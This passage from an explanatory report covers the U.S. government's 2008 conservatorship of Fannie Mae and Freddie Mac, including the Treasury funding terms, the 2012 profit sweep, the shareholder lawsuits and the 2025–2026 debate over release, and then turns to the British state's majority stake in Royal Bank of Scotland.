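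Conservatorship also put off the decision about what the firms should become. Receivership would have forced a reorganization within about five years, while conservatorship left the question to Congress, in the hope that it would act because it would not want the government running housing finance indefinitely.

### How the firms came to agree

The new law let the FHFA act without going back to Congress, but a contested takeover could have ended up in court. As recently as July, the regulator had said that both firms had adequate capital. Swagel recalls that its examiners needed some persuading that the firms they had overseen for years were in such trouble. Fannie Mae, the stronger of the two, also had some reason to expect to be treated differently from Freddie Mac.

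Paulson could have threatened to say publicly that he could not in good conscience invest taxpayers' money in the firms, which would probably have caused them to fail, but he did not need to. After meetings with Paulson, Lockhart and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, both boards consented on September 6.

Because the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac consented, the FHFA did not have to prove that either firm was insolvent. Under the U.S. Code, a board's consent is sufficient grounds for a conservatorship. Shareholders cannot hold directors liable for consenting in good faith. A firm that objects has 30 days to ask a court to remove the conservator.

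On Monday, September 8, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac opened as usual. The FHFA had chosen new chief executives and asked other staff to stay. It ended all lobbying by the two companies. Stopping dividends saved more than $2 billion a year.

The officials involved described the step as temporary. Bush (2008), in *Statement on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Corporations*, applied that word to all of the actions. The *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart* (2008) gave the aim as "returning the entities to normal business operations". Paulson called the coming period a "time out" in which policymakers would decide the firms' future. He noted that the Treasury's emergency powers would expire at the end of 2009, and that the firms would then have to start paying a fee and shrinking their own holdings. He expected these dates to push Congress toward reform, but none of them was a deadline for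 ending the conservatorships.

### The funding agreement, term by term

The Treasury signed a similar agreement with each firm. Paulson signed the U.S. Treasury and Fannie Mae's *Senior Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2008) for the Treasury, and Lockhart signed it for Fannie Mae as conservator.

The central term is the funding commitment. At the end of each quarter, accountants compare the firm's assets with its liabilities. If the firm has assets of 820 and liabilities of 830, the conservator may ask the Treasury for 10. The Treasury must normally pay within 60 days. The calculation leaves out the Treasury's own shares, since counting them as a liability would widen the gap with every payment. The money brings net worth back to about zero, so the firm stays solvent but builds no cushion.

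The limit was $100 billion per firm. The U.S. Treasury's *Frequently Asked Questions* said at the time that officials had deliberately chosen a large number to give markets confidence. According to Swagel, however, the figure did not get much discussion. The Obama administration raised it to $200 billion in February 2009, and that December removed the limit on support through the end of 2012. A fixed maximum has applied since then. The commitment has no expiry date, and the U.S. Treasury's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026) gives the unused part as $254.1 billion in September 2025.

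The Treasury also gave up most of its rights to withdraw. It cannot cancel the commitment on the grounds that the firm's finances have worsened or that the firm has broken other terms of the agreement. If the firm defaults on its debt and the conservator fails to ask for money, the firm's lenders can sue to force a payment. Under one clause of the agreement, none of this is a guarantee. Swagel writes that it was one in effect, and that the Treasury could not call the debts full obligations of the United States because only Congress could make them so.

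In return, each firm gave the Treasury a million senior preferred shares, which rank ahead of all the firm's other shares. The Treasury paid no cash for them, and they began with a liquidation preference of $1 billion per firm. Later payments raised the preference on these shares instead of buying new ones, so the preference was $11 billion once a firm had drawn $10 billion. The Treasury's emergency power to buy the firms' shares lasted about seventeen months and expired at the end of 2009. Because the Treasury already held all the shares it would need, its commitment could continue after that with no end date.

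The shares paid a dividend of 10 percent a year on the liquidation preference. By 2012 the preference was about $189.5 billion, which implies a dividend of about $19 billion a year. Dividends reduced the firms' net worth, so while the firms were losing money, the Treasury was partly funding its own dividends. Frame and colleagues count $36 billion of dividends through 2011, equal to nearly a fifth of what the firms drew. In August 2012 the Treasury and the FHFA replaced the fixed rate with a claim on nearly all the firms' profits.

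The agreement also included a quarterly fee, starting in 2010, to compensate taxpayers for the continuing risk. The Treasury waived the fee every quarter until suspending it in 2012.

In return for its support, the Treasury also received warrants to buy new ordinary shares amounting to 79.9 percent of each company for a nominal sum. It may use them at any time until September 7, 2028. Officials stopped at 79.9 percent because at 80 percent, Swagel explains, accounting rules would have required the government to add the firms' assets and liabilities to its own balance sheet.

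Federal agencies measured the cost of the rescue differently. The White House budget office treated the firms as outside the budget and recorded only the Treasury's cash payments to them, $95.6 billion in fiscal 2009. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the subsidy that year at $291 billion. In its 2025 accounts, the Treasury still left the firms off the government's balance sheet, partly on the ground that government control "was and is not expected to be permanent".

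The terms also required the firms to get the Treasury's permission to issue shares, pay dividends to anyone but the Treasury, or increase their debt by more than about a tenth. Each had to cut its own mortgage holdings by 10 percent a year from 2010, until they fell to $250 billion. The FHFA, as conservator, promised not to end the conservatorship without the Treasury's consent, except to place the firms in receivership.

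### How the money kept the firms out of receivership

The FHFA could easily have been forced to close Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because it must appoint a receiver once a firm's assets have been below its debts for 60 days. When a firm's capital falls very low, the FHFA's director must check at least every 30 days whether this has happened.

Freddie Mac met the first half of the test by the end of September 2008, three weeks after the takeover, when its liabilities exceeded its assets by $13.7 billion. The FHFA's *Quarterly Draws on Treasury Commitments to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2023) records a Treasury payment of $13.8 billion on November 24, 55 days after the quarter ended. Fannie Mae's net worth fell below zero at the end of 2008. It reported a deficit for thirteen quarters in a row, and the Treasury covered each one.

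Later payments usually arrived about three months after the end of the quarter. But the agreement lets the conservator ask for money early if a receivership is about to become mandatory, and the Treasury must then pay within 30 days, or sooner if it can. Paulson said on the day of the takeover that the commitment "will eliminate any mandatory triggering of receivership".

The table gives the payments in billions of dollars, by the year in which the deficit arose.

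| Year of deficit | Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 44.6 | 15.2 | 59.8 |
| 2009 | 6.1 | 60.0 | 66.1 |
| 2010 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| 2011 | 7.6 | 25.9 | 33.6 |
| 2012 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2017 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Total | 71.6 | 119.8 | 191.5 |

The firms drew $187.5 billion during the crisis and its aftermath, and another $4 billion in 2018 under the later terms.

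The original limit on Treasury funding would not have been enough for Fannie Mae. By the end of June 2011 the firm had drawn $98.7 billion, and its next deficit was $5.1 billion. Under the 2008 terms the Treasury would have owed it only another $1.3 billion. Without some other source of money, the 60-day rule that Congress had written into the law would have required a receiver. The 2009 increases in the limit prevented that. The FHFA could still have closed the firms, since heavy losses are also grounds for a receivership, but it was not required to.

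### Did it work?

In 2015, Frame and colleagues assessed the rescue against five objectives they thought a good rescue should have met. They were economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Atlanta, and the Federal Reserve had supported the takeover, so they were not complete outsiders. They still found that the rescue had fallen short on two of the objectives, though it had largely met the other three.

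One objective of the conservatorships was to keep mortgages available. On the first trading day after the announcement, the extra yield that investors demanded on the firms' mortgage securities over Treasury bonds fell by about half a percentage point, and mortgage rates fell by about 0.4 percentage points within a week. But yields rose again after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed later that month, and the gap closed only after the Federal Reserve announced in November that it would buy up to $600 billion of the firms' securities and debt. Frame and colleagues argue, however, that the Federal Reserve would probably not have bought them from insolvent firms. The longer record is stronger evidence for the conservatorships. The two firms guaranteed about 60 percent of new mortgages after 2008, while private securitization stayed close to zero.

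The rescue also met the objective of paying everyone who held the firms' debt and guaranteed securities, even holders of subordinated debt, who had agreed to rank behind other lenders. Frame and colleagues regard paying the subordinated holders as a small mistake, since these investors had accepted more risk and losses might have made others like them more careful.

Shareholders were supposed to lose everything, and in 2015 it looked as if they had. The ordinary shares had fallen from about $60 a year before the takeover to less than $1. The older preferred shares had also collapsed, leaving several small banks that owned them in distress. But a conservatorship does not cancel shares, and both kinds recovered much later. In September 2025 the Treasury valued its warrants alone at $78.6 billion. The earlier judgment that the takeover had met this objective now looks too generous.

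The rescue was less successful at using the firms to help the wider economy. Paulson had announced that their main job would be to make mortgages more available, but a year later Lockhart said the conservator's top goal was to conserve their assets. The firms made lenders buy back defaulted loans if the paperwork was flawed, even if the flaw had nothing to do with the default. This recovered money but made lenders more cautious about whom they lent to.

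A sharper conflict arose over borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth. They made up about 24 percent of mortgage borrowers at the end of 2009. In 2010 the Treasury began a program to forgive part of what some of them owed. The FHFA kept Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac out of it, arguing that forgiveness would encourage other borrowers to stop paying. The Treasury could not overrule the FHFA, because the U.S. Code bars other agencies from directing it when it acts as conservator. Economists disagree about whether forgiveness would have worked.

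The rescue failed most clearly on reform. Frame and colleagues wanted it to lead to a better housing finance system within a reasonable time. In February 2011 the Obama administration published three broad options without choosing one, which Frame and colleagues call "only a plan to develop a plan". A Senate committee approved a reform bill in 2014, but it went no further. By then the conservatorships were in their seventh year. Frame and colleagues thought the delay was making reform less likely, because the sense of urgency had faded and private investors were staying away until they knew what the government would do.

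## Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have not left conservatorship

By early 2012 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had spent more than three years in conservatorship, and the FHFA Office of Inspector General (2012), the agency's internal watchdog, saw "no end in sight". The FHFA's acting director thought taxpayers would probably never recover all their money. But by the end of 2013 the firms had paid the Treasury about $185 billion in dividends, nearly as much as the $187.5 billion they had drawn. They are still in conservatorship in late 2026, partly because of the terms of those payments.

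### Drawing from the Treasury to pay the Treasury

By 2012 the 10 percent dividend on the Treasury's liquidation preference had reached almost $19 billion a year. According to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of the 2012 Amendments to the Senior Preferred Stock Purchase Agreements* (2013), the firms had never earned that much in a year.

When profits did not cover the dividend, the conservator drew the difference from the Treasury. Each draw raised the preference used to calculate the next dividend. Suppose a firm has a preference of 100 and owes a dividend of 10, but earns only 6. It draws 4 to pay the rest. Its preference is now 104 and its next dividend is 10.4, so with the same profit it has to draw 4.4.

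When the firms drew on the Treasury's support to pay it dividends, the Treasury gained nothing because it was getting its own money back. Each of these draws also reduced the remaining support it had promised, which it could not increase after 2012. By the spring of 2012, nearly 17 percent of Fannie Mae's draws and 10 percent of Freddie Mac's had gone to pay dividends. Investors in the firms' bonds began to worry that dividends would use up the money meant to keep the firms solvent.

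Treasury officials had projected the problem some months before. In *Potential GSE Restructuring and Transition Options*, a draft memo to Geithner, Miller (2011) forecast that the firms would together earn roughly $13 billion to $15 billion a year from 2016, while their dividends would climb to $29 billion by 2022. The support still available would fall from $275 billion to $186 billion over the decade, or to $87 billion if housing losses were worse than expected.

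### The profit sweep

On August 17, 2012, the Treasury and the FHFA replaced the 10 percent dividend with a claim on nearly all the firms' profits, which became known as the net worth sweep. From 2013, each firm paid the Treasury any net worth above a small permitted reserve at the end of each quarter. The reserve started at $3 billion per firm and was due to shrink to zero by 2018.

Freddie Mac had a net worth of $8.8 billion at the end of 2012, so its first payment under the sweep was $5.8 billion, compared with $1.8 billion under the old dividend. As before, the payments did not reduce the liquidation preference.

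The sweep ended the circular draws, but it also kept the firms from leaving conservatorship in the normal way, because a firm that hands over all its profits cannot build up capital. The Treasury intended this, and in its announcement it ruled out letting the firms save their earnings and "return to the market in their prior form".

During the crisis, the firms had written down their deferred tax assets, which represent future tax reductions. Once steady profits returned, accounting rules required the firms to put these assets back on their books. Their net worth rose sharply, and the sweep took the increase. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (Ginsburg, 2026), the firms paid $130 billion in 2013, when the old dividend would have been $19 billion. By the end of 2022, they had paid $151.2 billion more than they would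 have under the old terms.

The sweep also left the firms with almost no capital to absorb losses. In December 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate, which lowered the value of the future tax reductions that the firms counted as assets. That accounting loss alone pushed both firms' net worth below zero, and they had to draw another $4 billion between them from the Treasury.

### Two accounts of its purpose

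The government said the sweep protected the Treasury's commitment. If the firms never had to draw on it to pay a dividend, the whole commitment would be available to cover losses. A week before the announcement, Fannie Mae's finance chief had publicly doubted that the firm could earn enough to cover the dividend every quarter.

Shareholders said the government had expected the profits and taken them. In the second quarter of 2012 Fannie Mae earned $5 billion and Freddie Mac $3 billion, well above their combined quarterly dividend of about $4.7 billion. At the later trial the shareholders showed that the Treasury and the FHFA had received a report on these profits two weeks before announcing the sweep, and had responded with a "renewed push" to adopt it. They also argued that the firms could have paid the dividend without cash by adding to the liquidation preference at a rate of 12 percent.

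Miller's memo partly supports each side. Its forecasts show the Treasury collecting the same net amount by 2022 with or without the sweep, so officials do not seem to have been expecting a windfall in December 2011. But the benefits the memo lists include giving taxpayers all future profits and emphasizing that the government would not rebuild the firms' capital in their existing form.

Protecting Treasury's commitment was a good reason to abandon a fixed dividend but a weaker reason to take all of the firms' profits. A dividend set at the lower of 10 percent or the quarter's profit would also have ended the circular draws, and it would have let the firms keep some earnings in good years. The decision to take the rest makes more sense as a policy of preventing the old companies from returning to business in their earlier form.

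### What the courts decided

In *Collins v. Yellen*, shareholders asked the U.S. Supreme Court to undo the sweep. The 2008 Act bars courts from restraining the FHFA's exercise of its powers as conservator, so the shareholders had to show that the agency had exceeded those powers. The Court ruled in 2021 that it had not. The FHFA had reason to be cautious about profit forecasts, and it could reasonably have concluded that the sweep served people who depend on a stable mortgage market. Adding unpaid dividends to the preference would only have postponed payment.

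The shareholders won on a constitutional point, but this did not get them their money. Congress had allowed the president to dismiss the FHFA's director only for good cause, and the Court held that the president must be able to do so at will. On the day of the ruling, President Biden used this power to remove the director, Mark Calabria, who had been preparing the firms for release.

Another group of shareholders had sued for damages in 2013. They relied on a rule of contract law that a party with discretion must not use it arbitrarily or unreasonably to deny the other side what it could fairly expect from the deal. The jury in the first trial, in 2022, could not agree on a verdict. In August 2023 a second jury found against the FHFA and awarded $612.4 million, and interest brought the total to $812 million.

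The FHFA appealed, arguing that the Supreme Court had already found its conduct reasonable, but the appeals court upheld the award on July 24, 2026. *Collins* concerned whether the agency had acted within its legal powers. The jury had to decide whether it had broken the shareholders' reasonable expectations, which an agency can do even while acting within those powers. Damages also leave the sweep's results in place, so they do not restrain the conservator. The court refused a separate claim for $48 billion, the price shareholders had originally paid, because returning it would have required cancelling their shares and reordering the firms' finances.

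The final judgment is small, about half a percent of the extra money the Treasury had received by 2022. The plaintiffs measured their loss by the $1.6 billion fall in the value of the shares on the day of the announcement. Claims that the sweep was an unconstitutional taking of property have been less successful. Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025) describes one such claim, whose dismissal a different appeals court upheld in August 2025.

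According to Ginsburg's opinion, the shareholders won partly because nobody had seen a sweep like this before. If the FHFA now sold new shares and later imposed another sweep, the buyers could not make that argument, so anyone buying shares in a release has to allow for that risk in the price.

### Why Congress did not replace the firms

The Bush and Obama administrations both left the firms' future to Congress. Few members wanted to restore the old arrangement, in which shareholders kept the profits while the public backed the debts, but members disagreed about whether the government should guarantee ordinary mortgages at all.

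In 2013 the House Financial Services Committee voted 30 to 27, with only Republicans in favor, to approve a bill that would wind the firms down over five years and leave most mortgage lending without federal backing. The bill never reached the House floor. Critics said it might make the 30-year fixed-rate mortgage scarce or expensive.

The Senate bill of 2014, written by Tim Johnson, a Democrat, and Mike Crapo, a Republican, would also have closed both firms. Private companies would have guaranteed mortgage securities and taken the first 10 percent of losses, and a new federal agency would have covered losses beyond that for a fee. The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill by 13 votes to 9. Six Democrats voted against it, mostly because they thought it did too little for poorer borrowers, and three Republicans opposed it on conservative grounds. The bill never reached the Senate floor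 because the majority was too thin and the chairman's own party was split.

By then Congress had no urgent reason to act, because mortgages were available, the firms were profitable, and their profits were going to the Treasury. *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and the Future of Housing Finance*, a briefing from the Real Estate Roundtable, a property-industry lobby group, reports that the House committee has since explored another overhaul but that no one has introduced a bill.

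### Letting the firms keep their profits

The Treasury and the FHFA changed the terms without a law. In September 2019 they agreed to let Fannie Mae build up a net worth of $25 billion and Freddie Mac $20 billion. In January 2021, days before the first Trump administration ended, they suspended the sweep until the firms met the FHFA's new capital rule.

The firms stopped paying the Treasury cash, but the Treasury kept its claim to the money. Its liquidation preference, the amount it could collect later, would rise by a dollar for each dollar of net worth the firms gained.

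The 2021 agreement also allowed the FHFA to release a firm without the Treasury's approval once the major lawsuits over the conservatorship had ended and the firm had high-quality capital of at least 3 percent of its assets. On January 2, 2025, eighteen days before the second Trump administration took office, the outgoing officials restored the Treasury's right to refuse a release. They also agreed that the FHFA would ask for public comment on how release might affect borrowers and the housing market before releasing a firm.

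None of this constrains a president very much, because the Treasury and the FHFA can amend the agreements again whenever both agree, and since *Collins* the president has been able to dismiss the head of either. The financial constraints on ending the conservatorships are harder to overcome.

### The capital gap and the Treasury's claim

In early 2026 the two firms had a combined net worth of $179 billion, according to the Real Estate Roundtable. The capital rule requires $328 billion ($187 billion for Fannie Mae and $141 billion for Freddie Mac), which leaves a gap of $149 billion. The firms together earned $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and at that pace they would need about five and a half years to close the gap.

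Fannie Mae's *2Q 2026 Multifamily Earnings Highlights* (2026) lists the company's net worth as $116.5 billion at the end of June, after 34 profitable quarters in a row. The company earned another $4.2 billion in the third quarter.

The gap is wider than this subtraction shows. The capital rule does not count the Treasury's preferred shares, because capital is supposed to absorb losses and these shares have a fixed claim ahead of other owners. The firms record the shares on their books at about $193 billion, which is more than their entire net worth, so they have no capital under the rule.

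Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have a combined net worth of $179 billion, but the Treasury's liquidation preference is about $400 billion. Roughly half of the preference reflects money the firms drew from the Treasury, and most of the rest matches profit they have kept since 2019. If both firms were liquidated at the values in their accounts, the Treasury would take the entire $179 billion and still be short by $221 billion. Keeping more profit would not reduce this shortfall, because the preference rises by the same amount. Another $27 billion of profit, for example, would raise net worth to $206 billion and the preference to $427 billion. For this reason, one analyst quoted in National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae g-fee gains outweighed by loss provisions, valuations* expects Fannie Mae's earnings per ordinary share to be zero every quarter.

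No investor would put new money into ordinary shares that rank behind the Treasury's $400 billion claim, so the Treasury has to decide what to do with the claim before a large share sale. Suppose the released firms would be worth $300 billion, and ignore the older preferred shares and any new money. If the Treasury cancelled its claim and used only its warrants for 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares, its stake would be worth about $240 billion and the old shareholders' stake about $60 billion. If it converted the whole claim into ordinary shares, it would own nearly everything.

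Converting the Treasury's claim into ordinary shares would also help the firms meet the capital rule, since ordinary shares count in full. But it would badly hurt the present shareholders, some of whom have spent years in court and are well connected in Washington. Cancelling the claim would give them tens of billions of dollars. The ordinary shares trade at a positive price mainly because investors think the Treasury might settle for less than the agreements allow.

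### Mortgage rates and the guarantee

While the firms are in conservatorship, the Treasury's funding commitment supports investors' belief that the government will cover any losses on the firms' securities. The commitment could continue after a release, but the unused $254 billion is only about 4 percent of the $6.6 trillion in mortgage securities the firms guarantee. Much of the market's confidence comes from the assumption that a government running the firms would not let them default.

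If a release weakened that assumption, investors would want a higher yield, and lenders would pass the cost on to borrowers. The Real Estate Roundtable warns that without a legal guarantee, mortgage rates could rise by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. On a 30-year loan of $300,000 that now costs 6 percent, that would add about $470 to $1,900 a year in payments. The group's members benefit from cheap mortgages, but its estimate is wide enough to reflect how uncertain the effect is.

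An explicit guarantee, for which the firms would pay a fee, would probably prevent most of the increase, but only Congress can provide one. An administration acting alone can keep the Treasury's commitment in place and hope that investors treat it as enough. However, the more convincing that support is, the more the result resembles the system that failed in 2008.

### The share sale of 2025 and 2026

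In May 2025 President Trump said he was seriously considering taking the firms public, and later that the government would keep its implicit guarantee. By August his officials were discussing a sale of 5 to 15 percent of the shares to raise about $30 billion. That would have covered at most a fifth of the capital gap. If the Treasury had sold its own shares, the sale would have covered none of the gap, because the Treasury would have received the money.

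A small sale would have set a market price and brought in new owners without ending the conservatorships. It would still have required a decision about the Treasury's claim, which the administration did not announce. In October Bill Pulte, the FHFA's director and the chair of both firms' boards, said the offering would probably have to wait until the next year (Inman, 2025).

The administration then turned to the firms to lower mortgage rates. On January 8, 2026, Trump ordered the purchase of $200 billion of mortgage bonds, and Pulte said that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy them. Such purchases raise the price of mortgage securities and so lower their yield, which lets lenders offer lower rates. The Federal Reserve had done the same on a larger scale in 2008. The lasting effect on mortgage rates was likely to be small, since $200 billion is about 3 percent of the securities the firms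 guarantee.

The order reversed a policy that had lasted through three administrations. From the start, the funding agreements had required the firms to shrink their own mortgage holdings, which expose them to losses when interest rates move. The order also showed how much the independence of the conservator, the FHFA, had weakened. In 2012 the FHFA had refused to let the firms join the Treasury's program to forgive mortgage debt, and the administration could not overrule it. By 2026 the president could dismiss the FHFA's director at will, and the director chaired both firms' boards.

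Shareholders took the order as a sign that the administration would rather use the firms than sell them. Bloomberg Law's *Fannie, Freddie Stock Woes Deepen as IPO Questions Mount* (2026) reported that both firms' common shares fell about 12 percent on January 16, leaving them more than 40 percent below their peaks the previous September.

The sale slipped further in June, when Pulte also became the administration's intelligence chief. Analysts quoted in Martinez's *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions* (2026) expected more delay, although some thought a formal departure from the FHFA might change that. Meanwhile, the government kept running the firms closely. In August it removed a dozen Fannie Mae officials, and an official attributed some of the cuts to advances in AI, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from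 Fannie Mae* (2026).

On October 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent effectively put off releasing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026) quotes him as expecting to tackle the firms' ownership "the next year, the year after". Bessent had long said that any release must consider its effect on mortgage rates.

### Release or continued control

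Supporters of release point out that the emergency is over. The firms have been profitable for years and have paid more than the $191.5 billion they drew. They paid $55 billion in dividends by the end of 2012, and Howe (2021), in *Despite constitutional violation, court rejects broad relief for shareholders of mortgage giants*, puts their payments under the sweep at about $200 billion.

Under the agreements, the dividends paid for the use of the Treasury's money and did not reduce its investment, just as interest payments do not reduce a loan's principal. But an ordinary borrower can repay the loan and stop the interest. The agreements generally barred Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from buying back the Treasury's shares without its consent, so they could not end the arrangement by doing well.

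The political case for release has become stronger. Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager, wants the administration to end the conservatorships by the end of 2027, and *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman* (McAlinden, 2026) reports his warning about what the next government might do with the firms. Ackman's fund owns a large stake in their ordinary shares and would profit from a generous release, but the bond-buying order is a fair example of what worries him. A president who can direct two firms with $7.7 trillion of assets can lower mortgage rates before an election without asking Congress for money, and any losses would appear later.

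Those who favor continued control point out that conservatorship already provides most of the financial benefits of release. The firms have been building a capital cushion since 2019, so taxpayers are better protected each quarter. Unless Congress set a price for the government's guarantee, release would give private owners the profits while the public still bore the risk of a disaster. Release might also raise mortgage costs, which voters would notice immediately, to reduce a political risk that few of them follow.

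On the finances alone, waiting looks like the better choice for taxpayers. But it leaves the firms open to political use, and a government is likely to find more uses for them the longer they stay in conservatorship. Ackman's timetable would in any case need a great deal of outside money. At its recent rate of profit, Fannie Mae would have a net worth of about $142 billion at the end of 2027, $45 billion below its requirement. Before investing, new investors would want to know what the Treasury meant to do with its claim.

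## Majority ownership at arm's length: Royal Bank of Scotland

A month after American officials took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without owning them, the British government agreed to buy most of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) but left the board to run it. Ministers remained somewhat involved in the bank's affairs, but the government's voting majority did little to change how RBS treated its customers. The state sold its last shares in May 2025, by which time the bank had changed its name to NatWest.

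### How the state came to own 84 percent

In 2008 RBS had more than 40 million customers and operated in more than 50 countries, according to the Treasury's press release *Government completes exit from NatWest* (2025). It had grown by buying other banks, most recently much of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. In 2008 alone, RBS recorded charges of about £32 billion on past acquisitions, according to the National Audit Office's *The first sale of shares in Royal Bank of Scotland* (2017).

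The Treasury did not foresee RBS's collapse. The National Audit Office's *Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom's banking system* (2009) describes internal papers from the start of October 2008 that called the bank's capital position reasonably strong but noted its growing dependence on short-term borrowing. Within a week, RBS could no longer borrow what it needed. The Bank of England began lending to it secretly on October 7, and the loans peaked at £36.6 billion. The Treasury covered part of the Bank of England's risk without telling Parliament, or even the two committee chairs whom it can normally inform in confidence.

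Emergency loans kept RBS open but did not add to its capital, so the government bought shares in three steps. By December 2008 it had paid £15 billion for 57.9 percent of the ordinary shares, and another £5 billion for preference shares that paid a fixed £600 million a year. In April 2009 it swapped the preference shares for ordinary ones, which freed the bank from the fixed payment and raised the state's holding to 70.3 percent. In December 2009 it paid £25.5 billion for a new class of non-voting shares. The state had now invested £45.5 billion and had a claim to 84.4 percent of the bank's value, but it still held 70.3 percent of the votes.

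The Treasury's last payment, of £25.5 billion, came with insurance under the Asset Protection Scheme. RBS would bear the first losses on £282 billion of its assets, and the Treasury would bear most of any further losses. As the National Audit Office (2010) explains, the payment was meant to let RBS absorb its share of the losses, and the Treasury promised up to £8 billion more if that proved too little. RBS left the scheme in 2012, after paying £2.5 billion in fees.

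### Why ministers did not take the whole bank

The government could have nationalized RBS under the Act it had passed for Northern Rock. According to the National Audit Office, officials saw public ownership as a last resort. They compared two other ways to make the banks solvent, buying their bad assets or giving them new capital. Providing capital was faster because it didn't require agreeing on a price for thousands of doubtful loans. It also put much of the cost on existing shareholders by diluting their stakes, though unlike Northern Rock's shareholders, they did not lose everything.

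Buying shares also made it easier for the government to exit. RBS stayed listed on the London Stock Exchange, where the government could later sell its stake in stages at the market price. To protect the listing, the government kept its holding below 75 percent of the ordinary shares, so its final £25.5 billion went into non-voting shares.

The drawback of this design was that the state had to share the company with private investors, who owned about 16 percent of its value but held nearly 30 percent of the votes. The directors had duties to those investors as well. Ministers could still have removed the whole board, since British company law requires only a simple majority for that, but they could not as easily have given the bank day-to-day orders.

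### UK Financial Investments

In November 2008 the Treasury set up a company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), to hold its bank shares. The government already had an office that looked after state-owned companies, but it chose a new body to convince the other shareholders in RBS and Lloyds that it would manage the shares commercially and not use them to carry out policy.

UKFI's mandate was to protect and create value for taxpayers and to plan the sale of the shares, while taking due account of financial stability and competition. It met RBS's board, voted the shares, and monitored whether the bank kept its promises on directors' pay.

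UKFI's independence was limited from the start. The Treasury owned it, set its budget, approved its directors and had the final say on any sale. UKFI often advised ministers on selling RBS in joint papers with Treasury officials, and the National Audit Office found that it was not always clear which views were UKFI's and which were the Treasury's.

Share-dealing law also limited when UKFI could sell, because it could not legally do so while it knew something important about RBS that the market did not. UKFI had such knowledge in 2013 and early 2014 because it was involved in the bank's new strategy, and this was one reason it could not sell earlier. An owner that is closely involved in a listed company's plans therefore has fewer chances to sell its shares.

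In June 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of members from both houses of Parliament, called UKFI a "fig leaf" for government interference (Mortgage Solutions 2013). It considered putting more distance between UKFI and ministers but thought this "extremely unlikely" to stop them from interfering, and recommended that the Treasury take direct responsibility (Mortgage Solutions 2013). The government kept UKFI until March 2018, when its staff moved to UK Government Investments, a different Treasury company which, by its own account, had "no mandate for any new investments".

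### Lending to businesses

Ministers wanted RBS to keep lending through the recession. They secured a commitment in the negotiations over the insurance scheme, where they had something to offer, rather than by voting their shares. RBS agreed to lend an additional £25 billion in the year from March 2009, with £16 billion for businesses and the rest for mortgages.

The commitment was legally binding, but it applied only on commercial terms and if customers wanted the loans. By September RBS was on course to meet its mortgage commitment, but its business lending had fallen by £9.1 billion. The Treasury's only formal penalty was to refuse further guarantees on the bank's borrowing, which would have weakened a bank it had just spent tens of billions of pounds strengthening.

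Some of the fall occurred because many firms were paying off debt and larger ones were raising money from investors instead. But RBS also did worse than its competitors. HM Treasury's *RBS and the case for a bad bank* (2013) cites a review by Andrew Large, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, which found that RBS's share of new loans to small and medium-sized firms fell from 40 percent in 2009 to a quarter in the first half of 2013.

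Large found that RBS had planned to lend more and had set aside the money to do it. The bank missed its own targets because no single person was responsible for small-business lending, credit approvals were slow, and lending more conflicted with making the bank safer. Fewer than one in four inquiries led to a loan. The state could do little about such problems with its votes, and it had partly caused the conflict between growth and safety, because its regulators were asking RBS for more capital.

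### Pay, and who ran the bank

Ministers had more success with decisions about a few well-known people. In January 2012 the board awarded the chief executive, Stephen Hester, a bonus of shares worth just under £1 million. UKFI did not block it, but Hester gave it up after the opposition threatened a vote in Parliament. In 2014 the board wanted to pay some staff bonuses of up to twice their salaries, which European rules allowed only with shareholders' approval. UKFI said it would vote against the plan, and the board dropped it.

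The state's votes decided only the second dispute. It is less clear whether they also led to Hester's departure, which he announced in June 2013. Mortgage Solutions reported that George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, was widely believed to be behind it. A majority owner seldom needs to hold a vote to remove a chief executive, because the board knows how the vote would go.

### The Global Restructuring Group

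RBS's Global Restructuring Group (GRG) dealt with business customers in financial trouble. In November 2013 Lawrence Tomlinson, a businessman advising the government's business department, accused GRG of pushing viable firms toward failure so that RBS, which another ministry mostly owned, could profit from fees and cheap property.

RBS's managers had decided how GRG treated these firms, and the firms had little legal protection. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial companies treat customers, explained that it had no conduct rules by which to judge GRG because most commercial lending in Britain is unregulated. Only firms with fewer than ten employees and below a financial limit of €2 million could take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

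The regulator commissioned an independent review, which found widespread mistreatment but did not uphold the charge that RBS had engineered firms' transfer into GRG. RBS set up a compensation process in 2016. Parliament could have regulated business lending at every bank, and the Treasury could have pressed the RBS board to replace GRG's managers. But state ownership in itself gave small firms in GRG no rights beyond those they would have had at a private bank.

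### Sales that Brussels required

To meet European subsidy rules, the Treasury and the European Commission agreed in 2009 that RBS would sell parts of its business within four years. The board had to carry out the sales whether or not it thought they were good business.

The hardest business for RBS to sell was a branch network serving small firms, later named Williams & Glyn. The Commission had made RBS agree to a sale but could not provide a buyer. In mid-2017 RBS still owned the network, and the Treasury was looking for another way to meet the bank's obligations. That September the Commission accepted a plan under which RBS would pay to help rival banks compete for small-business customers. The National Audit Office lists the uncertainty over Williams & Glyn among the reasons that the RBS share price stayed low during this period.

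### The argument of 2013

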